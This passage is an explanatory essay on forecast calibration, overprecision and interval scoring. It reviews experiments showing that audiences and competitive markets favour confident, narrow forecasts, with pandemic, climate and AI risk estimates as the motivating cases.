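# Why precise but miscalibrated risk models win influence, and lessons for AI risk estimates

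## Precision, calibration and the claim to be tested

A risk model turns data and assumptions about a hazard into numbers, such as how many people an epidemic will kill or how much a warmer climate will cost. Governments and journalists rely on these numbers because nobody can learn about such hazards by trial and error. The numbers often come with a statement of uncertainty, usually a range or a probability, which can be far too confident. In their Nature manifesto *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), Saltelli, Bammer and 20 colleagues warned that when attention centres on one number, people can overlook other estimates and explanations.

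Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to check because there is no series of past catastrophes to compare them with. Some researchers and company leaders nonetheless state a p(doom), their own probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Complaints about overconfident numbers tend not to distinguish between three faults. A forecaster may state a range that is too narrow. A reader may mistake a scenario, which describes what would follow from certain assumptions, for a forecast, which describes what its author expects to happen. Or a reader may treat one person's judgement as a measurement. Statisticians have good tools for detecting ranges that are too narrow, and most of the vocabulary for discussing these faults comes from their work.

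### The terms

A forecaster is calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. For quantities, forecasters usually give a prediction interval, which is a range with a stated probability that the outcome will fall inside it. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) defines the coverage rate, or coverage, as the fraction of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If a forecaster gives a hundred 90% intervals and 83 of them contain the true value, her coverage is 83%, when it should be about 90%.

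Precision is how narrow or specific an estimate is, whether or not it is right. "412 deaths" is more precise than "300 to 600 deaths", even if 550 people die. Statisticians mostly call this sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. Readers can therefore judge a forecast's precision the day it appears, but they can't judge its calibration until the outcomes arrive.

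Overprecision means stating intervals narrower than one's record or evidence warrants. Typically, someone gives 90% intervals for the length of the Nile and a series of similar quantities, and about half of the intervals miss the true value. Psychologists have found this repeatedly. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish it from overrating one's own performance and overrating oneself relative to others. Both of those reverse on some tasks, where people underrate themselves. Overprecision is more persistent. In the studies they review, 90% intervals contain the right answer less than 50% of the time, and asking the question differently changes the size of the error but does not reverse it. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, add that people are aware of gaps in their knowledge but do not know how to account for them in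 the probabilities they state.

Professional experience helps only in part. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968 found that forecasters were 53% confident in their accuracy but right 23% of the time, even though they received regular feedback. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Marco Del Negro compared forecasters' squared errors with their stated variance for US output growth and inflation between 1982 and 2022. One to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the stated variance, so a typical error was roughly 1.4 to 2 times what the forecasters allowed for. At horizons under a year, they tended to state too much uncertainty. The long-range result is also weaker for inflation,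 where the data never ruled out that squared errors matched the stated variance. Overprecision is therefore common but not universal, and in this survey it appears at longer horizons.

False precision means stating a number in a way that implies more knowledge than exists, for example by using decimals, a narrow range or a single figure. Saltelli and colleagues cite the projection of 510,000 British deaths from an unmitigated COVID-19 epidemic. That figure suggests two reliable digits, but the modellers' own limited check, on a single parameter, gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. Someone can commit false precision without stating an interval, and can also state badly overprecise intervals in round numbers.

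Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether a model has the right form. Suppose an epidemic model assumes that people go on mixing as usual while deaths rise. Its intervals may allow for an unknown infection rate, but not for the possibility that people stay at home. A model's own intervals usually omit this doubt because the modeller computes them by varying the inputs and leaving the equations alone. Saltelli and colleagues recommend varying everything uncertain at once, including the equations. When three of them did so for projections of how much land farmers will irrigate, the estimates spread more than fivefold. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski made the related complaint that experts acknowledged the uncertainties of data and modelling in words but did not measure them well.

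### Three kinds of forecaster

Gneiting and colleagues use an imaginary weather station to illustrate that a forecast can have either precision or calibration without the other. Each day, the state of the atmosphere is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The day's outcome is that number plus random noise, also with variance 1. One forecaster sees the state of the atmosphere and reports the remaining uncertainty honestly. Her 90% intervals are about 3.3 units wide and contain the outcome 90% of the time, so she is precise and calibrated.

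A second forecaster sees nothing of the day's conditions and issues the long-run distribution every morning. His intervals also contain the outcome 90% of the time, but they are about 4.7 units wide, so he is calibrated but vague. Real forecasters can always use this method. For example, a forecast of the highest temperature in Seattle on 4 July can repeat the historical distribution of highs for that date. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that the long-run frequency of an event will always be a reliable forecast of it, though few people would call it informative. Calibration alone is therefore easy to achieve. Gneiting and colleagues say forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

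A third forecaster, who is not in their study, sees the day's conditions, as the first one does, but believes the noise is half its real size. Her 90% intervals are only about 1.6 units wide, and they contain the outcome about 59% of the time. She is precise but miscalibrated, and on any given morning her forecast looks like the best of the three.

### Scoring an interval

To compare such forecasters one needs a score that takes account of both width and misses. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, propose the interval score, an idea they trace back to work of 1968 and 1972. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − α, it is

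score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which *y* falls outside the interval).

If *y* falls inside the interval, the second term is zero. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign before the score and treat it as a reward. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) drops the minus sign, so lower is better. The score is "proper", which means that no other interval gives a forecaster a better expected score than the one she believes.

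For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds a 20-point penalty. For example, one forecaster might state an interval of 90 to 110, and another might state 50 to 150 for the same quantity.

| 90% interval | Score if the outcome is 105 | Score if the outcome is 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 20 | 20 + 20 × 20 = 420 |
| 50 to 150 | 100 | 100 |

The narrow forecaster wins easily when the outcome is 105 and loses by a wide margin when it is 130. Her average penalty is 20 plus 400 times the share of forecasts that miss like this, so she draws level with her cautious rival's 100 when she misses one time in five. A calibrated 90% interval misses one time in ten. A forecaster who misses 15% of the time, always by 20 units, is therefore overprecise, yet she averages 80 and stays comfortably ahead of her rival. Larger misses lower the break-even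 point. If the outcome is 150 whenever she misses, her penalty for each miss is 820 and she falls behind once she misses more than one time in ten.

This is not a defect in the score, because the wide interval is miscalibrated too. If the outcome is always either 105 or 130, the interval from 50 to 150 contains it every time, despite its 90% label. A forecaster who said 90 to 130 would score 40 every time and beat both. The example shows that a reader who compares an overprecise forecaster with an excessively cautious one can prefer the overprecise one for a long time, with some justification.

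A single outcome helps even less. At the imaginary weather station, the honest expert averages about 4.1 points in the long run, the forecaster who repeats the historical record about 5.8, and the overprecise expert about 6.3, the worst of the three. Yet the overprecise expert scores better than the forecaster who repeats the historical record on about seven days in ten, and loses by a lot on the rest. Someone who compared the two on a single day would probably pick the worse forecaster.

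The choice of score can also matter when forecasts are judged on a single surprise. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one centred on 60 and fairly spread out, the other centred on 80 and sharper. If the count is 190, the logarithmic score ranks the more spread-out forecast higher, because it depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the value that occurred. A weighted version of the interval score ranks the sharper forecast higher, because its predicted values were closer to 190.

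Ten outcomes can reveal only large calibration errors. If the outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss on two or more of ten 90% intervals about a quarter of the time, so eight hits in ten proves little. Five or fewer hits would be strong evidence of miscalibration, since a calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in five hundred tries. Many risk models never accumulate ten comparable outcomes.

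Average coverage alone can mislead, even over a long record. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts from each of several methods for producing 95% intervals. Two methods had almost exactly the right coverage, with average widths of 4.00 and 3.79. The narrower one scored worse (10.64 against 9.55, where lower is better) because its intervals shrank to a single point when the quantity was hardest to predict, which would be the worst time for a disaster model to be overprecise.

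### The claim

The idea that precision itself wins influence has been around for a long time, mostly as a remark about incentives. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, describes a public that is impatient for solutions and rewards simple analyses with unequivocal recommendations. He also observes that economists often explain overconfident reporting by such incentives, but that analysis to support the explanation has been lacking. To test the idea one has to break it into parts:

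1. Audiences follow precise sources more than vague ones.
2. Competition between forecasters, the way people share claims and the habits of institutions all favour precise claims.
3. Nobody checks a model's calibration before it has had its influence.

Therefore precise but miscalibrated models gain more influence than calibrated ones.

The premises give an advantage to precise models, but a precise model can also be calibrated, like the expert at the weather station. The conclusion therefore needs a further assumption, that the evidence on the questions at issue is too thin to support a narrow interval. Where that is so, a calibrated forecaster has to be vague, and only an overprecise one can offer the precision that audiences want. Where evidence is rich, the assumption fails, and so does the claim about checking. Saltelli and colleagues give weather forecasting as the model case, because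 forecasters have tested their models against reality millions of times and users from airline executives to picnickers know how to allow for the uncertainty. The claim is therefore limited to questions with little data and outcomes that arrive late or only once, which plausibly include pandemics, long-run climate damage and AI catastrophe.

Precision may be incidental to a model's influence. Influential models may win because they come first, answer the question an official has asked, or carry a prestigious name. In *Policy impact of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team*, van Elsland, O'Hare and colleagues (2024) describe their own team's analyses as continuous, timely and robust. Timeliness fits this explanation, and they don't list narrow intervals, though a team's account of its own success is weak evidence about why others listened. If precision wins influence, a forecaster who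 honestly widens an interval loses some of it, whereas she would lose little if influence came from speed and relevance.

Experiments can separate the two by varying only precision. Suppose two groups of officials read briefings from the same institute, issued on the same date, with the same central estimate of 10,000 deaths. One group sees a range of 9,000 to 11,000 and the other a range of 3,000 to 30,000. If the first group relies on its briefing more, the reason cannot be speed, prestige or whether the briefing answers the question, since these are the same for both groups. The greater reliance could still be reasonable, because a narrow range from a calibrated source carries more information. A better test would therefore also show both groups the institute's record of past misses. If officials still rely more on the narrow range when that record is poor, precision is giving the forecasts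 more influence than their record justifies.

Historical cases are harder to interpret because the most precise model was often also the early, famous one. The useful comparisons are between models that appeared at about the same time, addressed the same question and came from institutions of similar standing, or between successive versions of one model where the later version has wider intervals. If officials used the wider version just as much, that would count against the claim. If ministers and newspapers repeated a central figure without its range, the narrowness of the range cannot explain the model's influence, although the false precision of a single figure still might.

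## Whether people prefer confident and precise advice

Psychologists have tested the first premise, that audiences follow precise sources more than vague ones, by giving people advice and varying how sure it sounds. Their results appear to conflict, partly because advice can convey confidence through its manner or its content. An adviser who says "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" sounds hesitant but predicts a single outcome. If she says "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win", she sounds sure of the probability but leaves the outcome uncertain.

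### Extreme probabilities and narrow ranges

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who stated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. According to an early account of the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers assessed 24 stocks and got the same number right, yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

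Price and Stone explain this with a "confidence heuristic," in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In their third experiment, an adviser's confidence affected how many correct predictions the students thought he had made.

Counting correct predictions ignores how well an adviser's stated confidence matches the outcomes. Suppose two advisers predict that each of 24 stocks will rise, one giving every stock a 65% chance and the other 90%, and 16 of them do rise. Both advisers have the same number of correct predictions. But the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall) is 0.22 for the cautious adviser and 0.28 for the confident one, and lower is better. The confident adviser would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

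Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied ranges instead of probabilities. In one of their studies, people saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the answer was 159. About 90% preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the answer. Yaniv and Foster (1995) conclude in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people trade accuracy against informativeness. They measure accuracy by dividing the distance from the range's midpoint to the answer by the range's width, so a lower figure means a more accurate estimate. The figure is 1.4 for "140–150" (14 divided by 10) and 0.06 for "50–300", but the second range tells the listener very little.

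This preference is not obviously a mistake. The ranges came with no stated probability, so a sensible person could have chosen either. On the interval score from the previous section, where lower is better, the narrow range scores 190 and the wide one 250 if both are 90% intervals. If they are 95% intervals, the penalty for a miss doubles, so the narrow range scores 370 and the wide one still scores 250.

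These respondents also knew the correct answer, unlike the audience for a forecast. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, argue that the delay before the outcome is known gives forecasters a reason to make narrow estimates, because they are rewarded immediately for being informative.

The same paper suggests that people also follow this convention when they produce estimates. Students gave 95% intervals for 42 general-knowledge quantities, but only 43% of the intervals contained the true value, and the typical student would have needed intervals 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Other students answered the same questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and their ranges were about as wide. Apparently the students asked for 95% intervals also gave the sort of range that is useful in conversation. In an online essay, Matthew Mandelkern and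 a co-author similarly argue that people want a guess to be broad enough to be accurate but narrow enough to be informative. Such a range gives a fair idea of the likely size of the error, but it is dangerous if a reader takes it for a real 95% interval.

### Stated uncertainty

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) varied the manner of advice separately from its content. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as a baseball game, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Summaries of the research in Chicago Booth Review (*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020) and an economist's blog (*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice*, 2022) show that small changes in wording mattered.

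| What the adviser said | Rating compared with a plain, flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but…" | Lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| A range for the total score | No lower |
| "I am X% confident that…" | About the same |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Higher |

People also preferred stated uncertainty when they had to choose between an adviser who made flat predictions and one who gave approximate chances. The blog post reports that in one comparison, 82.4% chose the second of two advisers when he gave chances, and 16.2% chose him when he made flat predictions.

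This is compatible with the stock experiments. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, so the students were choosing between strong and weak probabilities. Gaertig and Simmons similarly found that people's preference for a probability over a flat prediction grew as the probability got larger. People seem to be happy with probabilities and to prefer ones far from 50%.

People can rate advice highly without acting on it. Gaertig and Simmons, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who earned small bonuses for accurate forecasts. Each participant made a forecast and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. In most of the studies, they then chose which forecast to submit. Some saw only the best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also learned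 that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and in seven of these the difference was statistically significant. The effect was small. In the largest sports study, with 3,842 people, the interval raised the share of choices that favoured the model from 30.4% to 33.1%. In the one exception, a baseball study, the share fell from 50.6% to 49.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

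In one of the studies, 3,622 Americans predicted on 10 July 2020 how many confirmed COVID-19 deaths the United States would have by 1 August. Each then saw the forecast of one of 16 real models, with or without its 95% interval, and could revise their own. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the model's figure) to 1 (adopting it), their revisions averaged 0.48 without the interval and 0.52 with it.

Most of the gain came from people whose guess lay outside the interval. In the COVID-19 study, their average rose from 0.49 to 0.56. Among people whose guess lay inside, it fell from 0.43 to 0.37, presumably because they saw no need to change a guess that the interval suggested was plausible. This could be a problem for honest forecasters, since a wider interval includes more people's guesses. But the analysis was exploratory, and in several of the sports studies the interval slightly increased the model's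 influence even on people whose guess lay inside it.

Stating an interval can also make a forecaster more credible when the advice is worthless. In a baseball study with 1,233 participants, the adviser's guesses were random, yet adding a 90% interval raised the share of people's choices in his favour from 31.1% to 35.4%.

### Ranges and verbal hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on how readers react to uncertainty in official statistics. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000 people. A second added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third added a statement that the figure could be somewhat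 higher or lower.

On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the plain estimate, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge. The drop for the range could have been chance. Trust in the report's writers, in the same order, was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19. When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal hedge lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source, while the hedge reduced it by 0.21. Participants who opposed immigration trusted migration figures less, but they reacted to stated uncertainty much as everyone else did.

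The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a story about the labour market saw that unemployment had risen to either 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who had seen the range considered the figure slightly more uncertain than those who had seen the bare number (3.56 against 3.31 out of 7), but they did not trust the figure, the statisticians or the journalist any less. The word "estimated" alone had no detectable effect on perceived uncertainty or trust.

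Unlike a range, verbal hedges such as "I am not sure" and "it could be somewhat higher or lower" put no limit on how wrong the number might be. Readers have to guess, and they seem to assume it could be very wrong. In the first experiment, people thought the number much more uncertain after the verbal hedge than after the range. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a numerical range is precise enough to stop people from taking an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. Gaertig and Simmons similarly propose that people value signs that an adviser has thought intelligently about uncertainty. If so, people do reward precision, but they accept precision about the uncertainty itself.

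People's trust in a number can depend on the numerical format used to express its uncertainty. In an experiment with 1,200 people, van der Bles and colleagues tested several ways of reporting the large uncertainty around an estimated fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding a range of 17,000 to 215,000 to the estimate did not measurably reduce trust in the figures, but adding "±99,000" or giving the range alone did. A forecaster may therefore keep more trust by giving her best guess with a range than by giving the range alone.

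### Narrow against wide

So a single figure has little or no advantage over the same figure with a range. The claim about risk models depends more on whether people prefer a narrow range to a wide one, and fewer of the experiments provide evidence on that.

Gaertig and Simmons did compare intervals of two widths. In their last study, 1,959 people guessed how many of 100 survey respondents had given a certain answer, such as preferring politics to sports. Participants chose the adviser's guess 34.8% of the time when it stood alone, 40.6% when it came with a 75% interval and 40.8% when it came with a 95% interval. But the two intervals expressed almost exactly the same uncertainty, since a 75% chance of 50 to 62 is nearly equivalent to a 95% chance of 46 to 66. Because the adviser with the narrower interval wasn't claiming to know more, the study can't show whether people reward an adviser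 who does.

Van der Bles and colleagues came closer to such a test. They gave 877 people the same unemployment estimate with no statement of uncertainty, with the original range, or with a range half or twice as wide. Other groups read matching verbal hedges ("slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower). Across ranges and hedges, trust in the number averaged 4.06 for the smallest uncertainty and 3.75 for the original one. The largest uncertainty did not differ reliably from either. Stating less uncertainty therefore raised trust slightly at most, but even the widest range stayed within 10% of the estimate, and readers had no way of knowing whether that was a lot.

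### When people can see the record

The previous section proposed a test in which officials read forecasts that differ only in precision and also see the forecaster's past misses. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, ran a similar test with students. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their head and shoulders, then heard from an adviser who they learned had seen the whole body. The adviser named a ten-pound band and stated his confidence that it was right. Confident advisers averaged 95% and unconfident ones 30%. On a bell-shaped curve centred on the band, those figures correspond to 90% intervals about 8 and 43 pounds wide, so the confident advisers claimed roughly five times the precision. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy, and each group included some advisers who were right every time and others who were wrong every time.

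The second of their two studies had 377 participants. Some learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up a lottery ticket for a $100 prize. The table shows how far participants moved towards the adviser's figure, measured on nearly the same scale as in the COVID-19 study.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
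|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When feedback was free, the difference between confident and unconfident advisers could have been due to chance. Accuracy did matter, and people considered confidently wrong advisers the least credible. Without feedback, confidence made a large difference, but accuracy made none because people couldn't observe it.

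The results for paid feedback may be the most relevant to risk models, since users can often check a model's record with some effort. Most people never bought feedback, and those with a confident adviser were less likely to buy it than those with an unconfident one (35% against 53%). Confidence thus reduced the checking that would have exposed it. Confident advisers moved people who bought no feedback nearly twice as far as unconfident advisers did (0.83 against 0.42), but the two were equally persuasive among people who bought it.

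Sah and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which Tenney and co-workers gave participants hypothetical eyewitness testimony. An error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less damage to a less confident witness's. Overconfidence is therefore much riskier for an adviser whose mistakes will soon come to light than for a forecaster of rare catastrophes.

Seeing a model's track record does not always improve people's judgement. In one of Gaertig and Simmons' baseball studies, participants who had seen the model's past forecasts beside the results followed it less than those who had not, even though its forecasts were better than their own. In another study, seeing the record made people follow the model more. The record did not change the effect of adding an interval in either study.

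### Who the participants were

Most of these participants were students, online survey workers or ordinary news readers, and officials may react differently. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who did poorly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, relied on the confidence heuristic, taking high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who did well considered moderately confident advisers more expert, unless the situation seemed highly predictable. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence was lower.

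If government analysts resemble the more reflective participants, overprecise forecasts should impress them less. But Price and Stone found weak evidence that students who enjoyed effortful thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Both findings can be true, because enjoying thinking and doing well on trick puzzles are different traits. Together, though, they make it hard to predict how a trained reader would respond.

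The stakes were low as well. A participant in the COVID-19 study could earn 25 cents for a forecast within 5% of the truth. Nobody had to defend a decision in public or choose between policies when the range was too wide to show which was better. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions, where they may want a clear recommendation along with the forecast. They also limit their conclusion to intervals of reasonable size. Their example of a model forecast in the COVID-19 study ran from 140,000 to 158,000 deaths three weeks ahead, which is narrow enough to plan around. A range that reflects the real uncertainty about deaths in a new epidemic over a year might span a factor of ten, and people who readily follow the narrower forecast might still find such a wide one useless.

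## How competition and sharing favour precise claims

Precise claims could dominate public debate even if every reader treated narrow and wide ranges alike. Forecasters decide how precise to be, and then customers, editors and social media users decide which forecasts spread. If either group favours precision, the forecasts that reach officials will be more precise than forecasts in the field as a whole.

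### Selling advice

Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers are paid when people buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. Radzevick and Moore set up markets of this kind in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011). In one experiment, advisers competed to sell advice. In another, each adviser was paired with a customer. Advisers were overconfident in both experiments, which helped them sell, and competition made them more overconfident.

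On his blog, the behavioural economist Dan Ariely describes what seems to be an early version of this research. Volunteers guessed people's weights from photographs and earned money for correct answers. Before each guess, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers, who assigned percentages to weight ranges. An adviser might put 70% on 170 to 179 pounds and spread the rest over other ranges. The advice became more precise when advisers competed, but not when buyers could only accept or reject a single adviser, according to a New Scientist article reposted in *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* (Elfenbein, 2009).

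Competition drove overconfidence even in Radzevick and Moore's third experiment, which used advisers of varying quality to allow for the possibility that confident advisers really are better and buyers are right to seek them out. These markets were small laboratory games, though, and a research institute that expects to advise governments for decades has more to lose from a badly wrong estimate. Asked in the New Scientist article what a responsible scientific adviser should do if honest advice risks being ignored, Moore said he wasn't sure he had a great answer.

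### Prizes for the best forecast

A contest that rewards accuracy instead of sales may not solve the problem. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about her own average score can expect to do best by reporting her true beliefs, but many forecasters also want to rank above their rivals. In the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, the top 2% earned the title of "superforecaster" and free travel to a conference.

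Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled this motive in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). As Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018), each of two forecasters wants a mixture of a good score and a bonus for being the best. In simplified form,

payoff = (1 − *w*) × own score + *w* × (1 for beating the rival, 0 for losing),

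where *w* is the weight she puts on winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate her probabilities towards 0 or 1.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which every forecaster believes that an event has a 90% chance. Suppose there are two forecasters, and each gets half the bonus if they tie, as they do when both say 90%. If one says 95% instead, she wins the whole bonus whenever the event happens, which is 90% of the time. If the score is 1 minus the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, exaggerating lowers hers by only 0.0025 points on average, so she benefits from it once *w* exceeds about 0.6%. Her rival then has a reason to say 96%. If each can anticipate the other and *w* is above about 2.5%, both will say 100%.

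Intervals create the same incentive. At the imaginary weather station from the first section, the overprecise expert scores much worse than the honest one on average, but better on about 63% of days. A shrewder rival would make her interval only slightly narrower than the honest expert's. She would then get the better score whenever the outcome fell inside both intervals, which would happen on about nine days in ten.

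The honest expert could respond by narrowing her own interval. If both care only about winning, they will keep narrowing their intervals until their "90%" intervals contain the outcome half of the time. If they narrow them further, the wider interval wins more often. Coverage was also close to half in the psychological studies that Moore and Healy reviewed, but the people in those studies were mostly answering quiz questions, so competition probably doesn't explain their errors.

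An honest forecaster can even be certain to lose. Witkowski and colleagues imagine three forecasters: one knows the true probability of an event and states it, another says 100%, and the third says 0%. Whether or not the event happens, one of the two extreme forecasters gets the best score.

They propose holding a lottery for each event, in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises the further her score is above her rivals' average. The prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, and the chance that the most accurate one wins approaches 100% as the number of events grows. With few events, luck still has a large effect on who wins. If the event is a fair coin landing heads, a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance wins a single lottery only 62.5% of the time against one who gives it 100%. The method would be little help in choosing between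 models of a once-in-a-century pandemic.

Readers can also correct for exaggeration. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters appear overconfident, and that a decision maker can adjust for it. LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, published on an investment research site, suggests that investors shift market gurus' probabilities towards 50%. It is hard to know how far to shift them, because that depends on how much each guru wants to win.

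### Selection among honest forecasters

Overprecise forecasts can also win when nobody exaggerates. Suppose ten research groups estimate the same quantity, each with a true standard error of 10 units. Each group misjudges its own error by about 30%, some too high and some too low. If an official picks the group with the smallest stated error, that error will typically be about 6.3 units.

That group's 90% interval extends about 10.4 units on either side of its estimate (1.645 × 6.3). Since the true standard error is 10, the interval contains the outcome only about 70% of the time. The table shows how this percentage changes with the number of groups, if their misjudgements follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

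| Groups to choose from | Typical smallest stated error | Coverage of that group's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 88% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 82% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 70% |
| 50 | 5.1 | 60% |

With only one group there is no selection, and coverage is close to what it should be. As more groups compete, the winner becomes more overprecise, even though the typical group is as honest and skilled as before. An official who knew the groups were equally good could avoid the problem by averaging their stated errors.

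In practice, some groups are more accurate than others, so a narrow interval is partly a sign of skill. If the groups' true errors also vary by about 30%, the group with the narrowest interval out of ten has a true error of about 7.2 units. That is better than most, but the group states an error of about 5.2, so its 90% intervals contain only about 76% of outcomes. The official was right to prefer this group, but she should make its interval about 40% wider before relying on it.

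The example takes the groups' misjudgements as given. Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues (2019), in *Competing Models*, explain how one kind of misjudgement could arise. In their theory, several people study the same data and bid for an asset, such as a company, that is worth more to an owner who predicts better. Each bids according to how well she expects to predict, so the asset goes to whoever has the smallest expected error by her own model. That error has two parts:

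expected squared error = expected noise + uncertainty about the model's coefficients.

They illustrate this with two forecasters. Dr. A believes that only one variable matters, while Dr. B uses 100 variables, all of which matter. After five observations, Dr. A has a fair idea of her one coefficient, while Dr. B has learned little about her hundred. Neither has changed her view of the noise much, so Dr. A is more confident and wins the auction with the wrong model. Dr. A's expected error ignores the 99 variables she left out, a case of structural uncertainty.

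A dogmatic forecaster would win such an auction trivially. Montiel Olea and colleagues rule this out by giving everyone the same expected error before they see any data. They then simulate a contest with six variables, of which five matter, and 63 bidders, one for each possible combination of variables. With a single observation, a model with one variable wins. As the data grow, larger models start to win, and the true model wins more often.

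With plenty of data, models that omit relevant variables stop winning, because their poor fit shows up as noise and lowers the bidders' confidence. Models with superfluous variables can still win, but this is less serious because their predictions converge on the right ones. The advantage of an overconfident, oversimplified model therefore depends on data being scarce, as the claim about risk models assumes. The exception is when all the bidders treat the amount of noise as known. Poor fit then can't lower anyone's confidence, and some smaller model will beat a larger one however much data they have.

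The result applies to any process that selects the person who expects her own error to be smallest, not only to auctions. Governments do not auction off policy, but an official who looks for the narrowest interval selects modellers in a similar way.

### Models that fit the past too well

People may also judge a model by how well it explains what has already happened. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study experts who compete by offering interpretations of data that everyone can see. They assume that an audience will prefer model *m* to model *m*′ if

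Pr(data | *m*, prior beliefs) ≥ Pr(data | *m*′, prior beliefs),

meaning that *m* makes the observed data at least as likely as *m*′ does, given what the audience believed beforehand.

In the main example, an investor wants to predict whether an entrepreneur's next company will succeed. The entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. Every company actually had the same chance of success. An investor who knew this, but started with no idea what the chance was, would estimate it at 57%. A persuader who wants the investment says that the entrepreneur changed after the two failures, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%.

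The persuader's false model also fits the observed results better. It gives the sequence a probability of 8.3%, against 1.7% for the true model, so the investor adopts it. She also becomes slightly more certain, with the standard deviation of her beliefs about the chance of success falling from 0.17 to 0.16, although she is now using three results instead of five.

Competition between persuaders does not correct this. Schwartzstein and Sunderam explain that when one persuader offers a model that fits the data badly, a rival can offer one that fits better. Even a persuader who wants the audience to hold correct beliefs may do best with an untrue model that overfits the data but leads to those beliefs. Overfitting encourages overprecision because forecasters often estimate their future errors from how far their model misses past data. A model that fits the past too closely will then produce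 intervals that are too narrow.

However, fitting the data closely can also limit a model's influence, because it makes the data unsurprising and so gives people little reason to change their minds. For example, one successful free throw won't convince a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James, since ordinary players make free throws all the time. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competition tends to leave audiences close to what they already believed. An overfitted model could therefore beat its rivals but have little effect on policy, unless it supports what officials were already inclined to do.

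The theory also assumes that audiences can't come up with models themselves and don't take into account that an expert can choose a model after seeing the data. Statistically trained officials would probably do somewhat better, although Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that even social scientists find it hard to correct for this.

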